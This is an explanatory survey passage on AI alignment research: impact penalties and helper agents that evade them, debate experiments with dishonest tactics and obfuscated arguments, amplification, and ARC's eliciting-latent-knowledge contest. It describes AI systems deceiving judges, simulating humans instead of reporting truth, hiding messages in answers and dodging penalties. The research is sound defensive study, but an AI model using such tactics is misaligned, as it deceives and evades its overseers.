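A useful check is to ask whether the failure would persist in a larger model. More computing power would let an agent plan further ahead, so a failure caused by short plans should shrink. An agent that finds noise rewarding would still watch it with unlimited computing power, because the attraction comes from its goal. Aslanides suspected that a limitation of the planning method had distorted the behaviour of one noise-watching agent elsewhere in the experiments. The method needs an upper limit on utility, but this agent's utility has none, so he had to choose an arbitrary one.

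### Helpers that escape an impact penalty

The same check helps with a dispute about impact penalties, which charge an AI for making large changes to the world. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring the change in the agent's own abilities. Choose $N$ auxiliary goals, and let $Q_i(a)$ be how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$. The penalty for the action is

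$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(a)-Q_i(\text{do nothing})\big|$$

An agent that seizes a factory becomes better at achieving almost any goal, so it receives a large penalty. Turner hoped this would discourage an agent from gaining power even if its designers had given it the wrong goal.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong used small grid worlds to argue that an agent could avoid the penalty by building a helper. The helper pursues the agent's main goal but is not penalized, and it can keep the agent's own abilities at the level they would have had if the agent had done nothing. For example, suppose an agent on a grid could achieve its auxiliary goals to an average level of 0.5 if it did nothing. A helper that always obeyed the agent would raise this to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.4. But if the helper confines the agent to one corner so that the average stays at 0.5, the penalty is zero. The helper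 can then do anything that serves the main goal, however much it changes the world.

The agent may incur a penalty when it builds the helper. After that, the helper works whether the agent acts or does nothing, so comparing the two cases no longer counts what the helper does. An agent with a long future ahead might willingly accept that one penalty.

Turner replied that the examples count against a particular formula, not the idea behind it, which is that an agent should pursue its goal without gaining power to pursue it. An agent that builds a powerful helper to carry out its goal has clearly gained power in that sense. Turner also explored penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal, which would increase the penalty for building such a helper.

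The failure Armstrong found doesn't depend on the size of his grids, because the formula measures what one agent can do and a helper is a different agent. Turner is right that this doesn't refute the idea, but the idea can't limit an AI's behaviour until somebody finds a formula that expresses it.

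## Experiments with people standing in for ideal reasoners: debate and factored reasoning

Some idealized proposals depend on how people argue in ordinary language, which a grid world cannot represent. Researchers have tested a few of these proposals by asking people to play the ideal reasoners. When such an experiment goes badly, either the proposal or the people may be at fault. Researchers faced this problem with AI safety via debate.

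### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in a zero-sum game. Both systems see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

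For example, the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument rather than every consideration about each place. But if Alice and Bob are perfect players, each has chosen the strongest arguments available, so the result is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

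Irving and his co-authors supported this with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) Replace the judge with a fast program $H$ that accepts or rejects. Alice wins a debate about question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

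In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. Shannon used the same rule to work backward through a game of chess. Any problem in PSPACE can take this form, so perfect players can help a fast judge solve any of them correctly. Without debaters, the same judge could answer only problems that a fast program can solve alone.

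Counting prime numbers shows how much debate could achieve. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below $2^{100}$, a range of about $10^{30}$ numbers, and how many lie in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half and counts its primes in the same way. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and one test, but Bob has to know at every round which half contains the error. The theorem allows for this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power.

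Irving and colleagues also reported two small trials. In one, programs debated which handwritten digit was in a picture and together revealed six pixels to an image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent after a debate. In the other, people argued informally over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and those who knew how to play found it extremely difficult to lie. Both results were encouraging, but in both games the honest player could see the whole picture and so knew exactly which of the opponent's statements were false.

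### People play the game

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Christiano tried harder questions. Most came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics, according to the team's 2020 report, *Writeup*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they were looking for a fundamental advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical one.

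In the first debates, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to regain control of the conversation. The team changed the rules to stop each tactic and then looked for the next one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists the main changes.

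| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Steering the debate away from weak points | Debaters list separate claims, and each round takes up one disputed claim from the round before |
| Making true claims that together mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Deciding later what an ambiguous phrase meant | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
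| Raising the same question again to prolong the debate | Choosing the next claim costs points |
| Overstating confidence | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities |

Ambiguity was especially hard to handle. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the part under attack. Cross-examination prevents this by asking a copy of the debater, taken from the moment of the original statement, which meaning was intended. The copy doesn't know which part the opponent will attack. Nobody can copy a person, so the team suggested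 using a teammate who has read the debate only up to that point.

The last change in the table matters because a debater who only wants to win has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a claim is 98 percent likely, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge favours whoever gave the true outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.03 bits more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 7.6 bits less when it is false, which is about 0.12 bits less on average.

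### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes discovered a harder problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes was confident that, without friction, they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes could not find the mistake in the dishonest side's argument, which used Bernoulli's principle relating a fluid's speed to its pressure.

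Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps, at least one of which is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Suppose one of 100 steps is wrong and the judge has time to check only one. The honest debater has to pick a step at random, so the judge finds the flaw 1 percent of the time and the dishonest debater wins otherwise.

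Changing the rules to favour the critic doesn't help, because an honest debater may also need an argument with 100 steps, and a dishonest critic can say that one of them must be wrong without saying which. A judge who checks one step will always find it correct if the argument is honest, and 99 percent of the time if it is dishonest. If the judge started out thinking the two equally likely, finding one correct step would raise the probability that the argument is honest from 50 percent to only 50.25 percent. An even chance of finding the flaw would take 50 checks, and debate would then have little advantage over writing out the entire argument and having somebody check all of it.

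Random checks do work if an argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion can be false only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion would require at least 30 of the 100 steps to be wrong, ten random checks would find an error about 97 percent of the time.

A liar can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. In formal logic, suppose $F$ is false and $A$ is a statement that neither debater can settle. The liar claims both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these claims is false: the first if $A$ is false, the second if $A$ is true. The liar can split both claims again in a similar way, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, exactly one of which is false. In the physics debates, the liar instead chose plausible subclaims that had about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer was wrong. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments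 for every physics question they had been studying, and saw no way for a judge to distinguish them from honest ones.

### Whether the people or the procedure had failed

Some of the failures clearly came from the stand-ins. Judges hired online were often inattentive, so the team screened them. It accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be difficult for them. Some physics questions had more than one reasonable reading, so debaters could ask someone who didn't see the debate what the question meant. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after these changes.

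The team also looked for versions of each failure that did not involve people. For ambiguity, it considered a computation whose intermediate states are too large to describe in the transcript. A liar can describe such a state vaguely and change its details later, so even a debater with unlimited computing power can exploit ambiguity. In theory, cross-examination removes this size limit and extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

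The 128 logical claims do the same for obfuscated arguments. Factoring is another example. A quick test can prove that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A liar who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which nobody can do fast enough. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain how much easier the test is than factoring. The physics arguments were harder to expose because honest arguments about physics also have many steps. One honest argument already had around 30 claims when they had expanded it less than halfway.

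These examples show that the failure affects any debaters with limited computing power, not just tired or careless people. The 2018 theorem still holds for perfect players, who would find the bad step immediately, but it has little bearing on debaters that anybody could build. Barnes and Christiano estimated that if the debaters have to work in a reasonable amount of time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check.

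Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The experiments showed that people arguing dishonestly could often create this situation in ordinary language. Barnes noted that an AI might be better at this tactic than people are, so if the people had found no obfuscated arguments, that would have been weak evidence that debate was safe.

Later human experiments show how much the set-up matters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate made judges more accurate on questions about short stories. An earlier study by Parrish and colleagues, using the same set of questions, had not found this improvement. Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to three features of their debates: the judges decided when to stop, they could question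 the debaters, and they could not read the story at all, which gave the debaters a bigger advantage over them. But higher average accuracy doesn't rule out a successful dishonest strategy that nobody in the experiment tried.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed the first repair, doubly-efficient debate. A debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, instead of taking up one claim after another. In the example with 100 steps, Bob reads all of them, finds the bad one and shows it to the judge, who still has to check only that step. Bob doesn't need unlimited computing power, because reading the argument takes about as much work as writing it. A computer has checked the proof of one theorem about this method.

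The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the argument. A programming AI, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post, explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a human can judge is too long for the AI to produce. Doubly-efficient debate therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the original proposal's main attraction, that the judge could trust a huge argument after seeing a small part of it.

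### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), is meant to keep that feature. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge. If Bob gave that claim a probability of $p$, Alice's reward for saying "too low" is $1-p$ if the claim is true and $-p$ if it is false.

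To see how this deals with the 100 steps, suppose that Alice arranges them in ten groups of ten and that neither player can find the bad step. Bob says that exactly one group contains an error and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each group is 90 percent likely to be correct. When Alice picks a group, Bob says that each of its steps is 99 percent likely to be correct. Alice picks a step and says that 99 percent is too low. On average, this earns

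$$0.99\times(1-0.99)+0.01\times(0-0.99)=0$$

Saying "too high" also earns nothing on average. Bob never had to find the flaw. Because his estimates imply that one group must be wrong, they also imply that Alice's main claim is false. Alice gets an initial reward only to the extent that Bob's estimate of the main claim agrees with hers, so she would have done better to give the right answer. (The ten groups matter because Bob may have to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 100 have about $10^{30}$.)

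Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. Whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can keep the prover's average reward low. And an honest prover can earn a minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful. Together, these imply that if the prover settles on its best strategy, knowing that the estimator will respond as well as it can, it answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. The second result and the overall conclusion need further assumptions:

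- The honest prover knows the right answer to every subclaim in its argument.
- The argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the probability of the main claim.
- The human judge is right about the small claims at the end.
- Training actually leads the two players to these strategies.

Stability is hard to satisfy. Suppose now that all 100 steps are correct, but a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. Each estimate is wrong by only 1 percentage point, so Alice earns only 0.01 for exposing one, yet together they let Bob deny a true conclusion. The protocol gives larger rewards in later rounds to compensate, but Alice still loses if the argument is sensitive enough to small errors. A conclusion that fails only if at least 50 steps are wrong is much safer. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, the expected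 number of wrong steps is 1, so the chance of 50 or more is at most 2 percent.

The new protocol therefore stops the liar with 100 steps but doesn't help an honest debater whose argument, like a mathematical proof, needs all 100 steps to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence. They do not know whether most important questions have stable arguments.

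The proof that a suitable estimator exists also relies on an ideal procedure. The procedure builds Bob's estimates by correcting errors that Alice could exploit, one at a time, but each correction requires the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. The proof shows that the finished estimator would be small enough to run, but training would have to find something similar.

### Criticism of the repair

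In a July 2026 revision, the researchers reported that three new co-authors had found and fixed an error in the main theorem of their first preprint. The repair had therefore been public for about a year with a faulty proof.

Barnes had commented on the protocol when Brown-Cohen and Irving announced it in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can easily defeat liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so Barnes thought the hard part had always been accepting long honest arguments. Stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Irving and his co-authors agree that some questions remain out of reach even when both debaters know the answer.

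One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone outside the field, examines what happens when the evidence is not independent. Pieces that all rely on the same faulty source fail together, so adding more doesn't help. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces. A judge who checks the pieces one at a time would not notice the correlation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already said that their protocol could not check independence. Their 2026 revision leaves out the voting construction, so the criticism applies mainly to the first version.

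In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the assumption about training. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou concluded that model size was not the only problem, and that ordinary training may be unable to reach a good equilibrium even if one exists.

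This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes players who have already reached the equilibrium. It is also hard to tell whether the procedure or the stand-ins caused the failure, because the model was so weak that, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The same experiment with much stronger models would be more informative. If they failed in the same way, the protocol's users would have good reason to worry even if the proof is correct.

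### A person with unlimited copies

In Christiano's other ideal procedure, HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), a person answers a question without an opponent. They can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn, without limit. The hope is that this tree of people could answer questions far beyond any one person's ability, with a person still choosing every step.

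Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) how engineers might approximate it with a method called iterated amplification. They first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on larger tasks with the model's help, and the engineers train a second model to imitate the two together. That model imitates a tree two levels deep, and each repetition adds another level.

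HCH depends on people being able to break hard thinking into small pieces, which the research organization Ought called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Ought tried this with groups whose members each had little time and shared no memory. Such a group is a very limited stand-in for HCH because its members are different people and limited in number. If the group fails at a task, a larger tree or a better way of splitting the work might still succeed. Success on one kind of task would also be weak evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to split.

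One objection to HCH is that some knowledge may not divide into pieces. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar problems. People in a tree who each see one small piece never acquire that experience, and adding more copies may not replace it.

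Mistakes are another concern. Suppose each person asks ten copies for help and the tree extends three levels below the first person, making 1,111 people in total. If each makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody makes one is about 1 in 70,000. Asking several copies the same question and taking a majority vote would catch random slips, but not a mistake that the person always makes, because every copy would make it too.

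Barnes, replying to a reader, described an equivalent of obfuscated arguments in iterated amplification. Someone may split a question into parts that the trained model can't answer. For example, they might split the question of whether a large number has any factors into questions about different ranges of possible factors. HCH, an unlimited tree of people, could check every range and get the right answer. But the trained model can only guess, and its supervisors can't always tell a bad split that led to a wrong answer from a good split that led to a right one unless they unpack the entire tree.

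## Searching for the worst case: the eliciting latent knowledge contest

By early 2018 Christiano had concluded that iterated amplification needed fundamentally new ingredients. He looked for them entirely on paper. He would think of an algorithm for training an AI, then try to tell a plausible story in which the AI strategically deceived people and resisted correction. If he could, he rejected the algorithm, even if he thought the story unlikely. He also rejected any algorithm that would make an AI much more expensive to build, because developers might not use it.

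This is a higher standard than working well in practice, but Christiano thought it might be easier to apply. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out how it usually behaves. Researchers can test it on very simple imaginary cases, because it is supposed to work in those too. They also don't have to guess what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent.

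A failure story can also be wrong. One of Christiano's proposals, imitative generalization, was to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict an AI's data, such as video from a camera. In his failure story, the best model describes everything as atoms. People can use it to predict the video, but not to tell whether somebody has hacked the camera. He then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because the computer running the model is part of the world and can't simulate all of its own atoms. But a less extreme version seemed possible, in which the model uses simple concepts that are alien to us, so he went back to looking for a better proposal.

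### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied this method to a single problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for Christiano's research organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The problem was how to make an AI report facts that it knows but that people cannot see for themselves.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A neural network, the predictor, takes a camera's view of the room and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anybody to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but the predictor could predict it correctly only if it had in some sense worked out that the picture would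 be there.

The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, then rely on it in cases they can't judge. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words.
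- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened, so they agree on all the training data. When the video fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If people label 10,000 cases and get 1 percent wrong, the direct translator's answers will differ from 100 of the labels while the human simulator's will match them all, so training favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem remains without them.

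### Builder and breaker

They described their research as a game between a builder and a breaker.

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead.
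5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the honest reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another story; otherwise, the builder has to find another proposal. To win, the breaker must argue that the AI understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, but they argued that they did not need one yet, because every proposal so far had failed in cases where hardly anyone would doubt that the AI knew its answer was wrong.

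In most of Christiano and colleagues' stories, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. A person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has a variable for what is at each point in space. No real neural network is this tidy, but they argued that it would be odd for a good training method to fail just because the predictor was tidy, and that messiness would probably not make honesty easier to achieve.

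One round of the game concerns a penalty for complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. So the builder trains the reporter to minimize

$$\text{errors on the training questions} + \lambda \times \text{complexity}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Neither reporter makes any errors, so the simpler one wins. For example, suppose the human simulator takes 1,000 units to describe and the dictionary takes 300. The direct translator wins. The breaker then imagines a much larger predictor that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. The human simulator still takes 1,000 units, because people have not changed, but the dictionary might now take 5,000, so the human simulator wins. A penalty on computing time was harder to defeat, and Christiano and colleagues left open whether some clever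 set of training questions could make it work.

### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better proposals in January and February 2022 because none of its own had survived in the worst case. A 2019 bounty had paid people to find flaws in a design for a boxed agent, but this contest paid the builders. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win at least $5,000 without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the story. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

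The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges awarded $70,000 for the first 30 proposals, including $20,000 to Sam Marks, the largest award. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 on offer, but 32 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000 each.

The organizers were pleased with the quality of the entries, some of which contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But they had already considered most of the approaches, and the proposals were more similar than they had expected. This is some evidence that the organizers had not overlooked an easy answer. The evidence is weaker because the contestants all started from the same long report, which may have led them to the same ideas.

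### Rewarding varied answers

Some contestants began with two worlds that produce the same video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator gives different ones. The contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more, or whose answers changed when the predictor's internal state changed.

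The breaker answered with a reporter that picks at random one of the worlds a person would consider consistent with the video. It uses the predictor's internal state as its source of random numbers.

For example, suppose the diamond is missing in 10 percent of the videos that look normal, and people would guess this figure correctly. The random reporter then answers "stolen" for 10 percent of these videos. Its answers vary exactly as much as an honest reporter's, with an entropy (a standard measure of variety) of about 0.47 bits per answer. But its "stolen" answers are unrelated to the truth, so it misses 90 percent of the thefts. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only honorable mentions.

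### Rewarding answers that help another AI

Random answers are varied but not informative, which suggests rewarding usefulness instead of variety. In this family of proposals, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if the second AI does well. Random answers would be of little use to a second AI with limited computing power.

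The breaker's first counterexample was a reporter that hides messages in its answers. If the reporter has eight ways to say that the diamond is safe, its choice of wording carries 3 bits of information, so 100 answers can carry 300 bits about the predictor's state, even if every answer is false. The reporter can also encode information in invented answers to questions that people are unsure about.

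Contestants repaired the proposal in two main ways. They removed the reporter's freedom to choose its wording, for instance by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not invent each one separately.

The breaker then looked for questions that the consistency checks leave open. The reporter could give any answer about the far side of the moon without contradicting its answers about the vault. The builder can forbid irrelevant questions, but tampering can leave questions about the vault open too. If the video does not show whether anyone has tampered with the camera, the reporter can encode part of a message in its answer to that question.

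The counterexample based on freedom of wording is the stronger of the two. ARC thought this freedom was almost always available, and anyone can check the calculation. The other counterexample requires a reporter to hide messages in a consistent description of the world, and ARC was not sure that a reporter could always do this without an impractical amount of computation. It imagined cases where this was possible but counted them as a substantial extra assumption, so the repaired proposals won prizes even though they didn't solve the problem.

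### One story for many proposals

ARC's summary groups about 90 percent of the submissions into families by the counterexample that breaks them. Four other families show the range.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalize a reporter if another model could easily adapt it to predict people's behaviour | A human simulator with code so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to anything |
| Penalize a reporter if its answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | A predictor that stores facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect |
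| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, changing each reporter only slightly | A predictor that at some point adds a completely different way of predicting |
| Let the predictor save work by handing its translated conclusions to a model of human reasoning | A reporter that describes an imaginary computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs |

Grouping entries into families was efficient because one failure story could rule out many proposals. But it relied on the organizers to understand each entry, and they both looked for flaws and judged the entries. They acknowledged making many fuzzy judgment calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes. In the discussion of the results, one contestant complained that hidden messages would not help a reporter under their proposal. An organizer reread the proposal, conceded that they might have misunderstood it, and gave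 a different failure story. The contestant answered with a more precise version of the proposal.

The counterexamples are also weaker than the formal ones for AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent with a dogmatic prior never tries the other button, while ARC's breaker argues only that training could produce a bad reporter. That possibility is enough to refute the claim ARC wanted to be able to make, that a method works however the AI turns out. But it is little evidence of how often the method would fail in practice.

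### When a failure story is good enough

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked Christiano's method but asked how he knew when a failure story was convincing enough to make him look for a new algorithm. People had pointed out early on that iterated amplification would have trouble translating between two languages if the people in the tree knew only one of them. Christiano had discussed this example in about 2016 without giving up on amplification, which raised the question of what had changed since then.

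Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, and that there had probably never been a version of amplification without a failure story. But until mid-2017 he had thought the algorithm might work without too many big changes. He also said his views had stopped changing so quickly partly because he had spent some of those years on applied work.

Shah then described a story that seems to defeat every algorithm. Designers cannot consider every circumstance, so the AI may learn a rule that works in all the ones they considered and does something terrible in another. Christiano said he often starts from a story like this and makes it more concrete by asking what the rule is, what the circumstance is, and why the rule would lead the AI to kill people. Sometimes the details contradict each other, or it becomes clear that training would have favoured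 a different rule. He can never fill in every detail, so at some point he has to judge whether the rest could be filled in. Shah did not object, but said the method takes a fair amount of intuition, and did not feel able to use it without sharing Christiano's.

### Speculative dangers and experiments

Alex Turner, whose impact penalty Armstrong had criticized, made the more basic complaint that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another. Turner argued that they end up considering only a small, contorted set of solutions and lose touch with the real problem.

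Turner's example is an agent trained by being rewarded for approaching a diamond. The breaker points out that the agent might learn to want the reward instead of the diamond, and the builder abandons simple training for something much more complicated. Turner thought the outcome would depend on details that researchers could investigate. If the network had already learned about the world by predicting and imitating data, it might have a concept of a diamond but no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards might then teach it to value diamonds. Turner offered this only as a conjecture, but believed experiments could greatly reduce the uncertainty.

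Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who had written about the game, replied that its rules already allow for this. A builder can claim that a method will probably work, rather than that it always will, and can answer an unlikely counterexample by stating the assumption that makes it unlikely. If an experiment could test the assumption, the builder's next move can be to run it. Demski also thought that readers often mistake the breaker's stories for predictions. A researcher can say that an agent might seize control of its reward signal without expecting this to happen, because the point is that rewards alone cannot rule it out.

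Turner accepted much of this reply and said the complaint was about how people seemed to use the method in practice. But they still disagreed about how much experiments could show. Demski doubted that results from today's networks would apply to far more capable ones, and compared the problem to working out what lies beyond the next hill without crossing it. Demski also argued that a large enough network would already contain, by chance, some part that models the training process, and that training might strengthen that part. Turner answered that this argument would count against any training signal, even a perfect one.

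Later evidence gives each of them some support. Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, wrote that the evidence of the last few years made it seem more likely that training produces models that seek reward and try to avoid penalties for bad behaviour, as the breaker had feared in Turner's example. But that evidence came from observing real models, so experiments did bear on the question.

Demski's defence also does not fully cover the way ARC played, because ARC accepted counterexamples no matter how improbable they were. After about nine months of work on the problem, Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and did not expect ARC to settle for an easier problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. A reader called this a mistake. The reader argued that a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, because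 many different models fit the same data, and that no useful assumption of that kind holds for every possible model.

### What became of the problem

In December 2021 Christiano gave even odds that a worst-case solution existed and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not find a solution, and it changed the question. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and considers the reasons behind a prediction. Normally the predictor forecasts that a diamond will be visible because the diamond is there. If it makes that forecast for some other reason, the operators should be suspicious, even if nobody can translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

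Other groups tried to study the original problem by experiment. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such project on what trained models believe. But *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports that the problem made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into concrete experiments on current models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself moved toward mathematics. Its *Competing with sampling* set a more definite goal of estimating a neural network's average behaviour by analysing its structure, at least as well as by running it on random inputs. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Mike Winer, illustrates the difference between analysis and sampling with prime numbers. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate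 the average score. Suppose we check 100 numbers and their scores add up to 20.

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{20}{100} = 0.2 \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{20}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000002$$

When we sample, we assume that the other billion numbers resemble the 100 we checked. The mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the scores should balance out, and corrects it only for the numbers we checked. In the vault example, a reporter's good record on easy questions is also a sample, and the human simulator has a perfect record on those questions.

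*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) announced a first result for neural networks. For a simple type of network with random weights, ARC's method estimates the average output without running the network, and it is more accurate than sampling if the network is wide enough. Hilton, who had won prizes in the 2022 contest before becoming ARC's vice president of research, described this as part of the base case of a proof by induction. The next step, handling trained networks, should be much harder.

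ARC hopes to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Scrambled code, which defeated one family of contest entries, could also make a finished network impossible to analyse, so ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. Winer says that detecting predictions made for the wrong reasons is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, so it does not yet pass the test of being written out in full. Winer still mentions hacked cameras as a reason to want such a method.

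The new programme has also had critics. David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, wrote three posts about obstacles to it, and Hilton (2025) recommended them to ARC's own readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

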